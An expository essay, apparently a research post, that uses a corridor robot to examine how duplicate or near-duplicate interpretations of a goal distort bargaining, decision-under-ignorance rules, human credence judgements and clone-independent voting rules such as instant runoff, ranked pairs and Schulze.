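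A near-copy causes a different problem when it gains nothing from an option. Suppose R has a weight of 0.49, F has 0.5, and a near-copy of R has 0.01. R and F both value the spot between the locations at 0.7, but the near-copy values it at 0. If the robot can divide its time, it spends about 3% of it at location 5, to give the near-copy something, and the rest at the spot. If it has to choose one place and can't use a lottery, the product is 0 at the spot because the near-copy gains nothing there. The product is also 0 at location 4, where R gains nothing, and at location 5, where F gains nothing. An interpretation with 1% of the weight has therefore turned a clear compromise into a tie between all the options. A weighted average would still choose the spot, with a score of 0.693 against about 0.5 for either location.

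An interpretation that is indifferent between all the options can cause a tie even if the robot can divide its time. Greaves notes that the Nash solution gives almost no guidance once the agent has any credence in a theory that values every outcome equally. In the corridor, such an interpretation would gain nothing from any plan, so every plan's product would be 0. The agent could remove it from the bargain, since it favors no option. But if it valued location 5 at 0.001 and everything else at 0, it would count as an exact clone of R, because the Nash solution ignores scale. An arbitrarily small change in an interpretation's utilities can therefore switch it from making all plans tie to adding its full weight to R's.

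## What happens when nobody can say how probable each interpretation is?

Splitting R into R1 and R2 doesn't affect credence-weighted bargaining, because R1 and R2 share R's credence. After an ontological crisis, there may be no credence to share. The designer never considered a corridor with five locations, and nothing the robot can observe shows whether it should stand at the right end or three steps from the left, so it faces a decision under ignorance.

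We can apply results about decisions without known probabilities by treating "R is the right interpretation" and "F is the right interpretation" as two states of nature. This is an inference, and it requires both interpretations to share a scale, so that a value of 8 under R is higher than 7 under F.

### The equal-probability rule

The equal-probability rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state on the list the same probability and then maximises expected utility. Gustafsson uses two options, here called plans X and Y, to show how much the result depends on the list.

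| Plan | Value under R | Value under F | Average on {R, F} | Average on {R, F1, F2} | Worst value on either list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With two entries, X wins by 5 to 4. If someone splits F into F1 and F2, which value both plans exactly as F did, each entry gets a probability of 1/3 and Y wins by 5 to 4. Maximin selects X both times, because repeating a column doesn't change the lowest number in a row.

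In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared rules for making decisions without known probabilities by the axioms they satisfy. One of these, column duplication, requires that repeating a column, which represents a possible state, never changes the ranking of the options. The economist Ken Binmore considers this axiom indispensable. He asks why, if we know nothing about the states, we should accept a principle that treats a duplicated state as two different states with equal probabilities.

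Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds that the equal-probability rule assumes the list of states is known and will never need revising. He finds it odd that an agent could be so certain of the list while knowing nothing about how likely each state is. This objection applies well to the robot, which has just had to replace its own list of states.

Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, defended the rule by deriving it from two of the axioms behind expected utility theory. He showed that someone who knows the possible states, but has no information about how plausible each one is, must act as if they were all equally probable. But his proof assumes that the list of states is known, an assumption Binmore disputes.

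Even a principled list can give bad results. Gustafsson would count two states as distinct whenever some possible option has different outcomes in them. In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, so if each way counts as a state with equal probability, the person should bet against black. Goals have the same problem, because it is just as easy to come up with many strange readings of "stand at location 4".

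Schwarz thinks the rule looks better if it gives two states equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. But he points out that this version is no longer a rule for ignorance, because the agent first adopts credences and then acts on them.

### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson's answer to Binmore is that no plausible rule satisfies column duplication. He proves that the following five conditions cannot all hold:

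- **Expansion Consistency:** adding an option does not change the ranking of the others.
- **Symmetry:** if only two options are available, and swapping the values under two equally probable interpretations turns one option into the other, they are equally good. (Under ignorance, neither interpretation counts as more probable.)
- **Column duplication:** splitting an interpretation into duplicates does not change the ranking.
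- **Strong dominance:** an option is better than another if it is at least as good under every interpretation and better under at least one.
- **Transitivity:** if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

His proof uses abstract options, but we can apply it to the corridor example. Suppose there is also an annexe, a separate corridor that really does have four locations, and the robot could stand at its right end. That location has value under both R and F1 because it is three steps from the left end, but it has no value under F2 because it is not one step short of the right end.

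| Option | R | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right end of the annexe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. Start with the list {R, F} and only locations 4 and 5. Swapping the values under R and F turns one location into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good.
2. Split F into F1 and F2, which agree about both locations. By column duplication, the locations are still equally good.
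3. Open the annexe. By Expansion Consistency, locations 4 and 5 are still equally good.
4. Now compare location 4 with the annexe alone. Swapping the values under R and F2 turns one into the other, so by symmetry they are equally good. By Expansion Consistency, they remain so when location 5 is available too.
5. By transitivity, location 5 is as good as the annexe. But the annexe is better under F1 and no worse under R or F2, so by strong dominance it is better than location 5, which is a contradiction.

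The proof depends on what counts as a duplicate. In step 2, F1 and F2 are duplicates because they agree about the two available locations, but they disagree about the annexe. If duplicates have to agree about every option the robot could face, F1 and F2 aren't duplicates and step 2 fails. A rule can therefore ignore duplicates in this strict sense and still meet the other four conditions, for example by merging the duplicates and then applying the equal-probability rule. But it can't meet those conditions and also ignore interpretations that agree only about today's options.

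Assigning credences also blocks the proof. If R has a credence of 1/2 and F1 and F2 have 1/4 each, R is more probable than F2, so symmetry does not apply in step 4.

### What each rule gives up

Gustafsson lists the conditions that the best-known rules violate. The last column of the table applies each rule to the three options above.

| Rule | How it compares options | Condition it violates | Result on {R, F1, F2} |
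|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | By average value | Column duplication | Location 4 and the annexe tie, ahead of location 5 |
| Leximin | By worst value, then second-worst, and so on | Column duplication | Location 4 and the annexe tie, ahead of location 5 |
| Maximin | By worst value | Strong dominance | All tie |
| Hurwicz | By a weighted average of best and worst values | Strong dominance | All tie |
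| Minimax regret | By the largest shortfall from the best available option | Strong dominance and Expansion Consistency | All tie |
| Protective criterion | By worst value, ignoring interpretations under which the two options are equal | Transitivity | The annexe beats location 5, and the other pairs tie |

Leximin breaks maximin's ties, but it lets copies of an interpretation affect the result again. On {R, F}, locations 4 and 5 tie. Splitting F leaves location 5 with two values of 0 and location 4 with only one, so location 4 wins.

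Minimax regret has a different weakness. It selects plan X over plan Y because X's largest shortfall is 5 (under F), while Y's is 7 (under R). If a plan Z, worth 0 under R and 12 under F, is added, X's largest shortfall rises to 10, Y's stays at 7 and Z's is 8. The robot then switches from X to Y because of a plan it doesn't choose.

Minimax regret does solve the zero-point problem. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list another axiom, bonus invariance, under which adding a constant to every entry in a column should not change the choice. Maximin violates it, as we saw when we added 2 to F's utilities, and so does the Hurwicz rule. Minimax regret satisfies it because the added constant leaves every shortfall the same.

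### What a defender of maximin could accept

Losing strong dominance seems serious, because a robot using maximin would be indifferent between the annexe and location 5. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that agents who dislike risk need not satisfy strong dominance, and the economist Amartya Sen has argued that polite agents need not satisfy Expansion Consistency. Schwarz replies that the theorem also applies to an agent that cares about neither risk nor politeness, and a robot that only wants to be in the right place seems to be one.

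A defender could more simply use dominance to break ties between options with the same worst value. The annexe then beats location 5. It still ties with location 4, and location 4 still ties with location 5, so the amended rule violates transitivity instead. The violation is mild because it involves only ties. The rule never ranks one option above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first. It also satisfies the other four conditions, so I don't consider the theorem a strong objection to maximin.

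A related result has a more serious drawback. The economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1951 that any rule meeting a few weak conditions must depend only on an option's best and worst values. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof, which we can apply to the corridor example. Steps 1 to 5 show that location 5, with values of 1, 0 and 0, ties with the annexe, with values of 1, 1 and 0. An option with values of 1, 0.3 and 0 is at least as good as location 5 and at most as good as the annexe, so it must tie with both, and the same is true for any other middle value between 0 and 1.

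Suppose the list has 100 different interpretations. Location 4 is worth 1 under 99 of them and 0 under the other, while location 5 is worth 0 under the 99 and 1 under the other. Maximin, its amended version and the Hurwicz rule all produce a tie. None of them can give extra weight to the 99, because a rule that is unaffected by copies and uses no credences must treat 99 separate reasons the same as one reason listed 99 times.

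Doing without a list of interpretations does not help. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, assume that the agent knows only the set of possible consequences of each action. They show that two axioms again leave only rules based on the best and worst consequences. In the corridor, location 5 and the annexe both have the possible values 0 and 1, so without a list the agent cannot tell that the annexe is better.

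Another approach is to give each interpretation a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) endorses two principles for modelling ignorance. The symmetry principle treats all entries alike, and the embedding principle requires that an event's probability not depend on the list that contains it. A single probability distribution cannot satisfy both, because equal shares would give R a probability of 1/2 on {R, F} but 1/3 on {R, F1, F2}. The paper therefore uses a set of distributions.

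An agent with such a set still needs a way to choose between options. According to Binmore, the most popular method is to judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If R's probability could be anything between 0 and 1, an option's expected utility is lowest when almost all the probability is on the interpretation under which the option is worth least. The result is therefore maximin again.

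### New variants can only lower the worst value

Adding an exact copy of an interpretation makes no difference under maximin, but adding a single new one can change the choice. A new interpretation can lower an option's worst value or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. Suppose someone adds a variant of F that agrees with F about every plan except X, to which it gives a value of 0. X's worst value falls from 2 to 0, and the robot switches to Y, whose worst value is still 1. This can happen however long the list is, whereas under the equal-probability rule the influence of a single entry shrinks as the list grows.

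But many near-clones are harmless. If a new interpretation's values are within 0.1 of an existing one's for every option, adding it lowers any option's worst value by at most 0.1. For example, when R1 and R2 slightly prefer different sides of location 5, listing both raises that location's share of the robot's time only from 50% to 51%, the same increase as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A near-clone is dangerous when it agrees with an existing interpretation about almost every option but differs sharply about one.

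A long enough list of interpretations can make maximin useless. If the robot has to choose a single location, R and F alone give every location a worst value of 0. If it can divide its time, and someone adds interpretations that favour locations 1, 2 and 3, the robot spends a fifth of its day at each of the five locations.

The added interpretations need not be at all plausible. Schwarz imagines a friend who finds a plastic bag in the park and offers you a bet on its contents. You pay a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters written on it in green ink, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Maximin requires you to refuse, because you could lose a penny by accepting and can lose nothing by refusing.

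### Keeping only the most probable interpretations

An obvious remedy is to guard against the worst case among reasonably probable interpretations and ignore the rest. This requires at least rough credences. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that does this with world models. Each model predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. At each step, the agent does the following:

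1. It updates the probability of each model on everything it has observed.
2. It keeps the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a limit β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.
4. It follows that policy or lets a mentor, such as a trusted person, choose the action. It is more likely to ask if the mentor might do much better, and it always asks if every policy has a worst value of 0.

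Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help approaches 0. They also prove that, for a wide class of events, a limit close enough to 1 makes it very unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause one.

Applying the rule to interpretations of a goal is an inference. Two of the models could agree about everything except rewards, much as R and F agree about the corridor and disagree about its value. But Cohen and Hutter's agent observes its rewards, so it can learn which models predict them well, whereas a robot given its goal only once may never change its initial credences.

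The rule is also vulnerable to splitting. Suppose interpretations A, B and C have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and someone divides A into four versions, each with a credence of 0.10.

| Limit | Kept before the split | Kept after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | A and B | B and C |
| 0.65 | A and B | B, C and one version of A |
| 0.85 | A, B and C | B, C and three versions of A |

With a limit of 0.55, the most probable interpretation, A, disappears from the list. The robot stops guarding against outcomes that are terrible under A, although its credence in A is still 40%.

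A higher limit prevents this. The entries that the rule leaves out always have a total credence below 1 − β, so an interpretation with a credence of at least 1 − β keeps at least one version, however finely someone divides it, and one exact copy is enough for maximin. With a limit of 0.95, this protects every interpretation with a credence of 5% or more. Splitting can still change the decision by letting in other interpretations, as C enters when the limit is 0.65, but the robot then becomes more cautious.

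Cohen and Hutter's models form a set, so exact copies count once and only near-copies can cause trouble. But their safety result depends on near-copies. For any event that has not happened, the proof uses a near-copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent keeps this near-copy, it has no reason to cause the event. Merging the two models because they have agreed so far would remove this protection.

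The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the twin's probability divided by the true model's. If β is 0.999 and both w and c are 0.1, the guarantee is 90%. If we divide the true model's probability among ten near-copies, w falls to 0.01 and the formula guarantees nothing. The agent might still be safe, since it could keep a twin of one of the near-copies, but the theorem no longer shows it.

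We could avoid the effects of splitting by trimming values instead of interpretations. The robot would score each option by the highest value that the option reaches with a credence of at least β. Suppose β is 0.55 and an option is worth 0 under A, 6 under B and 9 under C. B and C have a total credence of 0.60, so the option scores 6 whether A is one entry or four. The rule uses only the total credence behind each value, which splitting does not change. It ignores A here only because a β of 0.55 allows the robot to ignore up to 45% of its credence.

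### Credences that depend on the list

Rules that use credences resist splitting only if the total credence for R stays the same when someone lists R1 and R2 separately, and it may not if people provide the credences. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probability judgements are biased towards an even spread over the categories they are given, which is called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared in leading experts in decision analysis.

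*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four experiments from a 2003 paper by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. Ding and Feldman randomly assigned each of 603 American participants to one of two wordings of the same questions. One wording suggested two possibilities, for example by asking how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day next week. The other suggested more possibilities, for example by asking how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The table shows the average answers.

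| Event | Even share with two possibilities | Even share with the longer list | Average answer, two possibilities | Average answer, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a scoring title contested by seven teams | 50% | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
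| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs with 100 applicants | 50% | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, including the one for the weekday question, where the longer list should raise the answer. The difference for IBM could easily be due to chance, and the evidence on the scoring title was mixed. In the job question, participants also read part of a recommendation letter, so the effect is not limited to people with no relevant information.

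The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and one result did not recur. When Ding and Feldman offered a choice between a certain $10 and $50 if IBM's shares rose most, 21% took the risk with the two-way wording and 24% with the longer list. The original figures, for a similar bet, were 23% and 11%. The wording therefore affected people's stated probabilities more reliably than their choices. Asking for ranges may not remove the bias, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's lower and upper probabilities too.

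None of these experiments asked about interpretations of a goal, but we can estimate what the bias would do there. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a mixture of a person's real support for an event and an even spread. Suppose a designer considers R and F equally probable, and the even spread makes up 30% of the designer's judgement. On {R, F}, R gets 50%. On {R1, R2, F}, the two versions of R get a total of

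0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 55%.

With ten versions of R the total is 62%, and it can never exceed 65%. The weighted Nash solution would give location 5 the same shares of the robot's time. Copying R would therefore still increase its weight if the credences came from people, but much less than under equal weights, which give R 67% with two versions and 91% with ten.

As with padded lists, the remedy is to settle the credences of R and F before dividing them. Binmore formally proposes a rule of this kind for agents that meet an unforeseen possibility. The agent keeps its old probabilities for the old events and gives each new event only a lower and an upper probability. If F had 40% before anyone noticed that F1 and F2 differ, F still has 40%, and F1 has somewhere between 0 and 40%. Any option that has the same value under F1 and F2 keeps its old expected utility. But the 40% is a judgement about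 a list with two entries, and a designer who had started with a different list might have given F a different probability.

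## Can clone-independence conditions from voting theory solve the problem?

A credence-weighted rule resists copying only if someone sets the totals for R and F before dividing them. Voting theorists have studied a condition called independence of clones, which needs no such totals. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate never changes the result, except for which copy wins. Several practical voting rules meet this condition.

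However, the condition only covers copies of candidates. When interpretations vote on where the robot should stand, they are the voters, so an extra copy of R can still decide the result under a clone-independent rule.

### Putting the interpretations on the ballot

The condition covers copied interpretations only if the interpretations are the candidates and something else provides the rankings. For example, the robot's overseers could rank R1, R2 and F by how well each expresses what the designer wanted. Rankings could also come from test cases, which are situations where people already know the right behaviour. Each test case would give one ranking, based on how close each interpretation comes to that behaviour. The theorems about clones use only the rankings, so we can infer that they hold for interpretations as well as for politicians.

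Using test cases as voters brings back the counting problem. Someone who writes ten slightly different corridors in which R does better than F has in effect cast ten votes for R, and a clone-independent rule counts them all. People are easier to count, provided that nobody can vote under several names.

The condition is also useful when interpretations vote and some of the options are copies. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) describes a robot that can wade across a stream in rain boots or walk to a bridge. Algorithms vote by ranking the plans on criteria such as speed. If someone lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, the vote for wading may split. The moral parliament had the same problem when R1's and R2's delegates split between the two sides of location 5. A clone-independent rule would have sent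 the robot to one of those sides, but it would not have settled how many delegates R deserved.

### Tideman's criterion

The criterion goes back to a school election. When Tideman was 12, he ran against a girl called Michelle for class treasurer and expected to lose. He nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one member of such a set never changes either of the following:

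- whether some member of the set wins
- whether a given outsider wins

Clones in this sense can differ from each other. Voters may strongly prefer one to another, as long as no voter ranks a third candidate between them.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the criterion with a group choosing a restaurant, and the same numbers can be applied to the corridor. Suppose 100 people rank the interpretations and 52 of them prefer R to F. Then someone replaces R with two separate entries, R1 and R2. Of the 52, 26 rank R1 first and R2 second, 26 rank them the other way round, and all 52 put F last. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, F now wins with 48 votes to 26 each for R1 and R2, even though nobody has changed their mind about R and F.

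A copy can also help a candidate. In a Borda count, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose a share p of the voters prefers R1 to F, and someone adds k copies that every voter ranks just below R1. R1 then gets k + p points per voter on average, and F gets (1 − p)(k + 1). R1 wins whenever

p > 1/(k + 2).

R1 needs more than half the voters to win with no copies, more than a third with one copy, and more than a tenth with eight. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard ways of training AI systems on human preferences implicitly use a Borda count. Researchers working on clone-robust reward learning are trying to fix this sensitivity to copies.

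### Rules that pass

Tideman checked 13 existing rules and found only two that met the criterion. One is of little use because it declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat each other in a circle. The other is instant runoff, also called the alternative vote. Voters rank the candidates, and the rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first places and moves those votes to the next candidate on each ballot. In the example where R has 52 supporters, R1 and R2 tie for last place with 26 votes each. Whichever the rule eliminates, its votes go to the other, which beats F by 52 to 48.

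This works for any set of clones. When the rule eliminates a clone, that clone's votes go to another clone, because no voter ranks an outsider between them. The last remaining clone therefore has the same votes that a single candidate would have had at that stage. Some rules give candidates points for their positions on the ballots and repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest. Freeman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, instant runoff is the only one of these rules that is clone-independent. Rules that simply elect the candidate with the most points, such as plurality and Borda, are never clone-independent.

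Ranked pairs, which Tideman invented, takes the majorities from head-to-head comparisons, from largest to smallest, and fixes each one in the final ranking unless it would contradict those already fixed. R1 and R2 have equal majorities against any outsider, so the rule keeps both or drops both. The majority between R1 and R2 decides only which of the two ranks higher.

The Schulze rule also uses head-to-head majorities, but it compares chains of them. If most people prefer F to M and most prefer M to R, there is a path from F to R, and its strength is the smaller of the two majorities. A candidate wins if its strongest path to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest path back. A path through both R1 and R2 is never stronger than one that skips either, so an extra clone cannot strengthen one outsider against another. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives the full proof.

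The following example compares the five rules on a set of rankings from Conitzer and colleagues, with their three options replaced by R, F and M. M is the interpretation that values locations 4 and 5 equally. The last column shows how the same 23 people might vote after someone divides F.

| People | Ranking of R, M and F | Ranking after the division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | R, F, M | R, F1, F2, M |
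| 4 | R, M, F | R, M, F1, F2 |
| 5 | F, M, R | F1, F2, M, R |
| 4 | F, M, R | F2, F1, M, R |
| 4 | M, R, F | M, R, F1, F2 |
| 2 | M, F, R | M, F1, F2, R |

| Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | F, with 9 votes | R, with 8 votes |
| Borda | M, with 25 points | F1, with 43 points |
| Instant runoff | R | R |
| Ranked pairs | F | F1 |
| Schulze | F | F1 |

Dividing F hurts it under plurality, helps it under Borda and makes no difference under the other three rules. One of those three selects R and the other two select F, so a designer who wants clone independence still has to choose between them.

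Tideman objected that instant runoff can make a candidate lose because some voters moved it up their ballots, and that it can reject a candidate that would beat every other head-to-head. Suppose 40 people rank R, M, F, 35 rank F, M, R and 25 put M first. M beats R by 60 to 40 and F by 65 to 35, but instant runoff eliminates M in the first round. This is a serious drawback for an agent looking for a reasonable compromise between interpretations, and ranked pairs and Schulze don't share it.

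### Ties in ranked pairs

Tideman proved that the original ranked pairs rule was clone-independent if there were no tied contests or equal majorities other than those that clones produce. In *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) showed that the rule could violate clone independence without this assumption. In their example, nine voters rank seven candidates, and ten of the 21 head-to-head contests have the same majority. The original rule could consider equal majorities in any order. One candidate can win under some of these orders, but only when a rival's clone is on the ballot.

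The corrected rule uses one voter's ranking to order the tied contests. That voter ranks the clones together, so the order treats them alike. The correction matters more for a panel of a few overseers than for a national election, because equal majorities are common with nine voters.

Ties for first place also need care. If R1, R2 and F tie and the agent picks one at random with equal chances, an R wins two thirds of the time, as it would under duplication with equal weights. Tideman's solution was to draw a voter at random and choose the tied candidate that voter ranks highest.

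### Which clone should win?

Tideman's criterion leaves open which member of a clone set wins. This matters if R1 and R2 give different instructions when the robot meets an obstacle. A stronger condition, composition consistency, settles it in two steps:

1. Treat each set of clones as a single candidate and apply the rule.
2. If a set of clones wins, apply the same rule to its members alone.

A rule is composition-consistent if it always selects the winner of this procedure when applied to the whole ballot at once. Instant runoff is not composition-consistent. Suppose 27 people rank the options R1, R2, F; 25 rank them R2, R1, F; and 48 rank them F, R2, R1. Instant runoff eliminates R2, and R1 then beats F by 52 to 48. But R2 would beat R1 by 73 to 27 in a contest between the two. The robot adopts R1 because instant runoff never counts the F supporters' preference for R2 over R1.

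The Schulze method fails in a less obvious way. In the example with 23 people, suppose they preferred F1 to F2 by only 12 to 11. The path from F2 through M and R to F1 includes R's majority of one over F1, so it is as strong as F1's direct majority over F2. The Schulze method therefore ties F1 and F2, although F1 would win if they were the only candidates. Ranked pairs selects F1. Zavist and Tideman proved that their corrected version of ranked pairs always puts clones in an order that it could also produce for the clones alone.

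We can give composition consistency to any rule that treats all candidates alike by carrying out the two steps. Clone sets can contain smaller clone sets, so the agent has to start with the largest and work inwards. Tideman considered and rejected a simpler version, in which the rule first looks for clones and eliminates all but one of each set. He wrote that such rules have "ragged edges", where a tiny change in the votes moves an election from one method of counting to another. For example, if a single voter moves an outsider between R1 and R2, those two stop being clones and the procedure changes completely.

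### Candidates that only look like clones

Zavist and Tideman justify the word "clone" by imagining the candidates as points in a space of attributes. If two candidates are at the same point, no voter has a reason to rank a third between them. Zavist and Tideman acknowledge that the converse does not hold, since two candidates at different points may be next to each other on every ballot just because no voter happens to have preferences that would separate them.

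Suppose the ballot includes R, F, "never leave the left end" and "keep pushing against the right-hand wall", and everyone ranks the last two at the bottom. Those two are clones by Tideman's definition, although they tell the robot to do opposite things. This is harmless in the election, where neither would win, but treating them as one interpretation elsewhere would be a mistake. For example, an agent that used clone sets to shorten its list before applying maximin could stop guarding against one of the two extremes.

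Whether two candidates are clones depends on the voters and on which other candidates they rank, much as sameness based on available options depends on what the robot can do today. Clone status is therefore not a rule for deciding whether two interpretations are distinct.

### Near-clones

With many voters, exact clones almost never occur, because some voter will rank a third candidate between any two. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures of how close two candidates are to being clones. The deletion distance, α, is the share of voters we would have to remove so that everyone left ranks the two next to each other. The swap distance, β, is the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed per ballot to bring the two together.

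The measures can disagree about which pair of candidates is closer. In one of his examples, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters put candidates 1 and 2 next to each other, and the tenth puts one first and the other last, with 98 candidates in between. For this pair, α is 0.1 and β is 9.8. Candidates 1 and 3 have one candidate between them on four ballots and none on the rest, so both distances are 0.4.

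A low distance between two candidates is weak evidence that they are similar when the list is short. Delemazure shows that the average of α over all pairs of candidates is always (m − 2)/m, where m is the number of candidates. So with four interpretations, some pair must be next to each other on at least half the ballots, however different the interpretations are.

He then asked whether the clone-independent rules also ignore near-clones. If removing either near-clone must leave the result unchanged, no reasonable rule succeeds, however close the two are. His proof applies naturally to the corridor example. Suppose 50 people rank R, M, F, another 50 rank F, M, R, and one ranks R, F, M. M and F are exact clones, and R and M are near-clones because only one person in 101 ranks F between them.

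- If R wins, removing R should make its near-clone M win, but F beats M by 51 to 50.
- If M wins, removing M should make its clone F win, but R beats F by 51 to 50.
- If F wins, removing F should make M win, but R beats M by 51 to 50.

Every possible winner breaks the condition because M is close to both R and F, which are far from each other. The same fact made it impossible to group interpretations by closeness.

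A weaker condition requires only that at least one member of the pair can drop out safely. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze also fail this condition at any distance above zero. The next table applies Delemazure's example for instant runoff to 401 people, only four of whom put M between R1 and R2.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 99 | R1, R2, F, M |
| 99 | R2, R1, F, M |
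| 99 | M, R1, R2, F |
| 100 | F, M, R1, R2 |
| 2 | R1, M, R2, F |
| 2 | R2, M, R1, F |

Instant runoff eliminates M, then F, and R1 beats R2 by 300 to 101. Without R2 on the ballot, the rule eliminates F first, and M beats R1 by 201 to 200. M also wins if R1 is missing instead. So someone who wanted the robot at location 5 could get it there by listing a near-copy of R, although the rule prevents this with exact copies.

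With three candidates and a single winner, the weaker condition is easier to meet. Instant runoff satisfies it if at most a third of the voters separate the pair, and ranked pairs and Schulze satisfy it however many do. Ranked pairs and Schulze also satisfy it with more candidates if the number of voters is odd and the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, has at most three candidates. Delemazure notes that the Smith set is usually this small in large elections. But the weaker condition still allows some spoilers. R1 could win without R2 on the ballot and lose to F with it, as long as R2 would also lose to F if R1 were off the ballot.

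### How often near-clones change real results

Delemazure tested the rules on three collections of real rankings:

- **Scottish local elections:** 1,070 elections with 3 to 14 candidates. He kept only ballots that ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 voters in each.
- **Mini-juries:** 2,581 groups of five people, each ranking four statements on a topic such as universal basic income. A language model had written the statements to summarise the participants' opinions.
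- **Figure skating:** 48 competitions in which 7 to 9 judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters.

No Scottish election contained exact clones, even though parties often put up several candidates. Exact clones appeared in 46% of the skating competitions and in 36.5% of the mini-juries, compared with 17.3% for random rankings of the same size as the mini-juries. The Scottish near-clones were usually similar candidates, since 99.4% of the pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked together came from the same party.

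The table shows how often Delemazure could remove either member of a pair without changing the result, except by replacing one member with the other. Near-clones here are pairs that some voters separate, but no more than 20%.

| Collection | Rule | Exact clones | Near-clones | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-juries | Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 62% |
| Mini-juries | Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% |
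| Mini-juries | Borda | 91% | 71% | 54% |
| Mini-juries | Plurality | 91% | 73% | 48% |
| Scottish elections | Instant runoff | None found | 94% | 76% |
| Scottish elections | Ranked pairs | None found | 94% | 78% |
| Scottish elections | Borda | None found | 84% | 72% |
| Scottish elections | Plurality | None found | 84% | 66% |

In figure skating, all four rules passed for every near-clone pair, because most competitions had a clear winner. All four also satisfied the weaker condition for at least about 90% of all pairs, including pairs with nothing in common. Delemazure concludes that the weaker condition may be so easy to meet in practice that meeting it means little.

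The mini-juries most closely resemble a panel of overseers ranking machine-written interpretations, and their results are the least reassuring. In a jury of five, near-clones are a pair that exactly one person separates. That one person made the result depend on the list for about one pair in six, even under the clone-independent rules, and for more than one in four under Borda and plurality.

A clone-independent rule therefore guarantees that exact clones won't affect the result, and it is a useful but incomplete improvement for near-clones. Ranked pairs with the corrected tie-break seems the best choice of the three. It is composition-consistent and handled near-clones about as well as instant runoff. It also depended less on losing candidates. In 95% of the mini-juries, removing a loser never changed its result, compared with 90% for instant runoff.

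We can also work out when a near-clone cannot change the result. Suppose d people separate R1 from R2 on their ballots. If we moved R2 next to R1 on those ballots, the two would be exact clones, and a clone-independent rule would give the same result with or without R2. Removing R2 leaves the same ballots whether or not we moved it first. So removing R2 can change the real result only if changing d ballots could also have changed it. The designer can check whether the election was that close, but the final margin is not enough to tell, because R1's victory by 300 to 101 depended on M having one vote fewer than F in the first round.

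### Copies that get different scores

Clone independence also assumes that voters judge a copy as they judge the original, which may not happen if each entry is tested separately. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies websites such as Arena, which rank AI models by having users vote between answers from two anonymous models. It cites an experiment in which researchers submitted identical copies of a model and one finished several places above the other. The models are matched closely enough for chance to affect their ranks. When the paper was written, the top model beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time.

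Hays and colleagues prove that companies can gain by submitting copies even if all users have the same tastes. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, which gives the company another chance to rank first by luck. In the corridor, if R and F are equally good and each entry gets its own sample, then R1, R2 and F each have a one-third chance of coming first. R1 or R2 therefore wins two thirds of the time, although no voter favours R. The effect shrinks as the number of votes grows.

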